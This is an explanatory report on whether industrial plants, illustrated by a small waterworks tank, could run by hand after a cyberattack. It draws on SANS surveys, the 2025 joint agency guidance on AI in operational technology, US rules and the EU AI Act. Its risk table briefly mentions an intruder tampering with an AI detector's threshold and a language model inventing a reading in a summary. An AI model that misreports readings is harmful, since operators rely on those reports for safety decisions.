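*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. Only 15% said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they could partly do so, and 40% did not know. In a separate survey, every security chief who answered expected production to continue even if the company's office IT were fully compromised.

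The contrast is weaker than it looks. Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two groups answered different questions, and that SANS did not publish how many chiefs took part. Seven security suppliers also sponsored the survey. But it is hard to see how a sponsor would benefit from 40% of practitioners admitting they don't know whether their plant could run by hand, and if they don't know, the plant has probably never tried it.

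Forty-eight hours is also a modest target. According to Hinton, 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months.

The tank shows why manual running is harder than it sounds. It fills and drains every two minutes, so a person doing the controller's job would have to switch the pump 1,440 times a day. A sensible operator would instead leave the pump on and partly close a valve, so that about 10 litres a second flow in to match what flows out. If the inflow were 5% too high, the level would rise by 1.5 cm a minute and climb from 0.65 m to 0.8 m in ten minutes. Someone would have to read a gauge and adjust the valve about every ten minutes, day and night. Two days of this take six eight-hour shifts, which is a lot for a utility with two operators. It also requires a gauge and a valve that work without the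 network. (A real water tower is much larger than the tank, so its operators could check it less often.)

Practice would show whether the staff could manage, but it is uncommon. In the SANS survey, 29% of organisations tested their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% had never formally tested them. The security chiefs required IT security staff to attend 83% of drills, but required plant managers and frontline operators to attend only 58%. An earlier SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual running, though apparently fewer could follow such a plan for two days.

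Among organisations that tested every year and had fully built OT into their recovery plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are guesses, and organisations that run drills probably have more money and staff to begin with.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in OT

In December 2025 CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published joint guidance on using AI in OT. It covers machine learning of all kinds, including learned defences, and has four principles:

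1. Understand AI: learn its particular risks, check that the supplier developed it securely, and train staff to question its output.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task: ask first whether an established technology would do, then examine the data, the supplier and the fit with existing equipment.
3. Establish governance and assurance: decide who is responsible for what, and test the system away from production before installing it.
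4. Build in oversight and fail-safes: monitor the AI, keep people involved in decisions, and plan for its failure.

The agencies also describe ten risks. The examples in the table apply them to the waterworks.

| Risk | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Cyber-attack on the AI | An intruder raises the detector's threshold |
| Poor data | The level sensor reads wrongly during training |
| Model drift | The town uses more water and the alarms start |
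| Lack of explainability | Nobody can work out why an alarm sounded |
| Operator overload | False alarms distract staff from a real fault |
| Regulatory compliance | An inspector wants to know why the pump stopped, and there is no record |
| Dependency | Staff forget how to run the pump by hand |
| Interoperability | The detector cannot read an old controller's data |
| Complexity | Staff have one more system to repair in an outage |
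| Reliability | A language model invents a reading in its summary |

Depending on AI can affect how well operators detect incidents, as well as how well they run the plant manually. Human operators noticed 20% of the incidents in the SANS survey, and they might notice fewer if they relied on a model to monitor the plant. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

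The agencies hold people responsible for safety and advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Operators should also know how many false alarms there are for each real event. At the tank, there were about 55 in a year with an attack.

The agencies are less firm about AI in general than about language models, saying only that AI "may not be reliable enough" to make critical decisions independently. A person overseeing the system could not react in time to save a generator, so fast processes still need conventional protection that acts automatically.

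When a plant pushes data out to an AI system, the agencies want the data to pass through a staging area that keeps an audit trail. They advise buyers to ask whether a product can work on site without an internet connection, and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

Operators are advised to decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. They should also write down how to bypass or replace the AI and include this in their incident plans. Bypassing a detector that only raises alarms is easy, since the tank's PLC runs the pump without it. It is harder if AI has been choosing the set points for years and nobody remembers the old ones.

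The guidance is sensible but contains few numbers. It doesn't say how many false alarms are too many or how quickly an operator should be able to take over, perhaps because the answers differ so much between plants. It is also based on expert judgement, with no data on whether plants that follow it have fewer accidents. The contributors included Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell learned defences, but the advice to consider simpler technology first doesn't favour their products.

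### What the law requires

The guidance is voluntary. In the United States, binding rules differ by industry. Operators of the main power grid must meet cybersecurity standards or face fines, and in 2025 federal regulators approved a new standard that will require them to monitor traffic inside their more important control networks, though not to use machine learning. Major pipeline operators have had to follow federal security directives since 2021. Factories that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong and maintain their relief and shutdown equipment, whether or not an attack is the likely cause.

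Water utilities have some of the weakest rules. A 2018 law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems, but Braham, with 1,700 people, is too small to be covered. There also seems to be no federal law specifically about AI in industrial safety equipment.

The government has made little more progress in its own buildings. Greig reports that only seven of the 22 agencies reviewed by a government watchdog had fully met a requirement to list their connected devices, which was due in September 2024. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, has urged CISA to issue a binding directive on OT, which would apply only to civilian federal agencies.

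The European Union has broader laws. Its NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in energy, water, transport and other sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight, record-keeping and, where appropriate, measures against poisoning and evasion. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, high-risk AI includes safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

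Those duties will apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

Many learned defences may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Under *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. In the European Commission's examples, AI that looks for anomalies in a power grid's operating data to support decisions such as a shutdown is high-risk, but AI that only monitors the grid's network traffic for security is not.

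By this reasoning, a detector that monitors messages to the tank's PLC would be exempt, while one that monitors the water level and helps the operator decide when to stop the pump would probably be covered. An autonomous defence that stops the pump itself would be more likely to count as a safety component, because the category includes systems that control or limit possible harm, according to the summary of the Commission's draft guidelines in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. But under the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the provider determines the system's intended purpose, which seems to give suppliers a reason to describe a detector as a cybersecurity product even when operators will rely on it for safety.

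There is some evidence that regulation helps. The SANS Institute (2025) found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but almost 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. But regulated sites tend to be larger and better funded, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

### What small utilities can afford

OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including better funding for operators that lack resources. John Strand, who owns a security firm, is sceptical of reports full of recommendations. In comments published by The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, he calls the advice excellent but 15 or 20 years late, and says some old systems cannot be replaced or even isolated without causing serious operational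 problems.

His objection applies more to replacing controllers and redesigning networks than to adding a float switch. The measures in this section differ widely in cost and supporting evidence.

| Measure | Evidence | Difficulty for a small utility |
|---|---|---|
| Independent switches and relief valves | Physics and long use against accidents | Low for a tank, if staff test them |
| Redesign that starts from the worst outcome | Physics for each change, judgement for the whole | A few days of an engineer's time, plus any building work |
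| Physics and logic rules | Experiments on testbeds and simulators | Low for a few rules, high for hundreds |
| Practised manual operation | Real attacks in Ukraine and the United States | Enough staff to cover several shifts |
| The 2025 guidance on AI | Expert judgement | High if followed in full, though much of it is unnecessary without AI |

Staffing is probably the hardest of these problems to solve with equipment. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Neighbouring utilities could agree to lend each other operators, but this would help less in an attack like the one in July 2026, which hit dozens of systems in one state at once.

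A small waterworks could still start with a one-afternoon test. Staff would disconnect the PLC, run the tank using the gauge and the valve, and lift both float switches by hand. This would show whether the valve turns and the switches work, and roughly how many people they would need for the other 47 hours.
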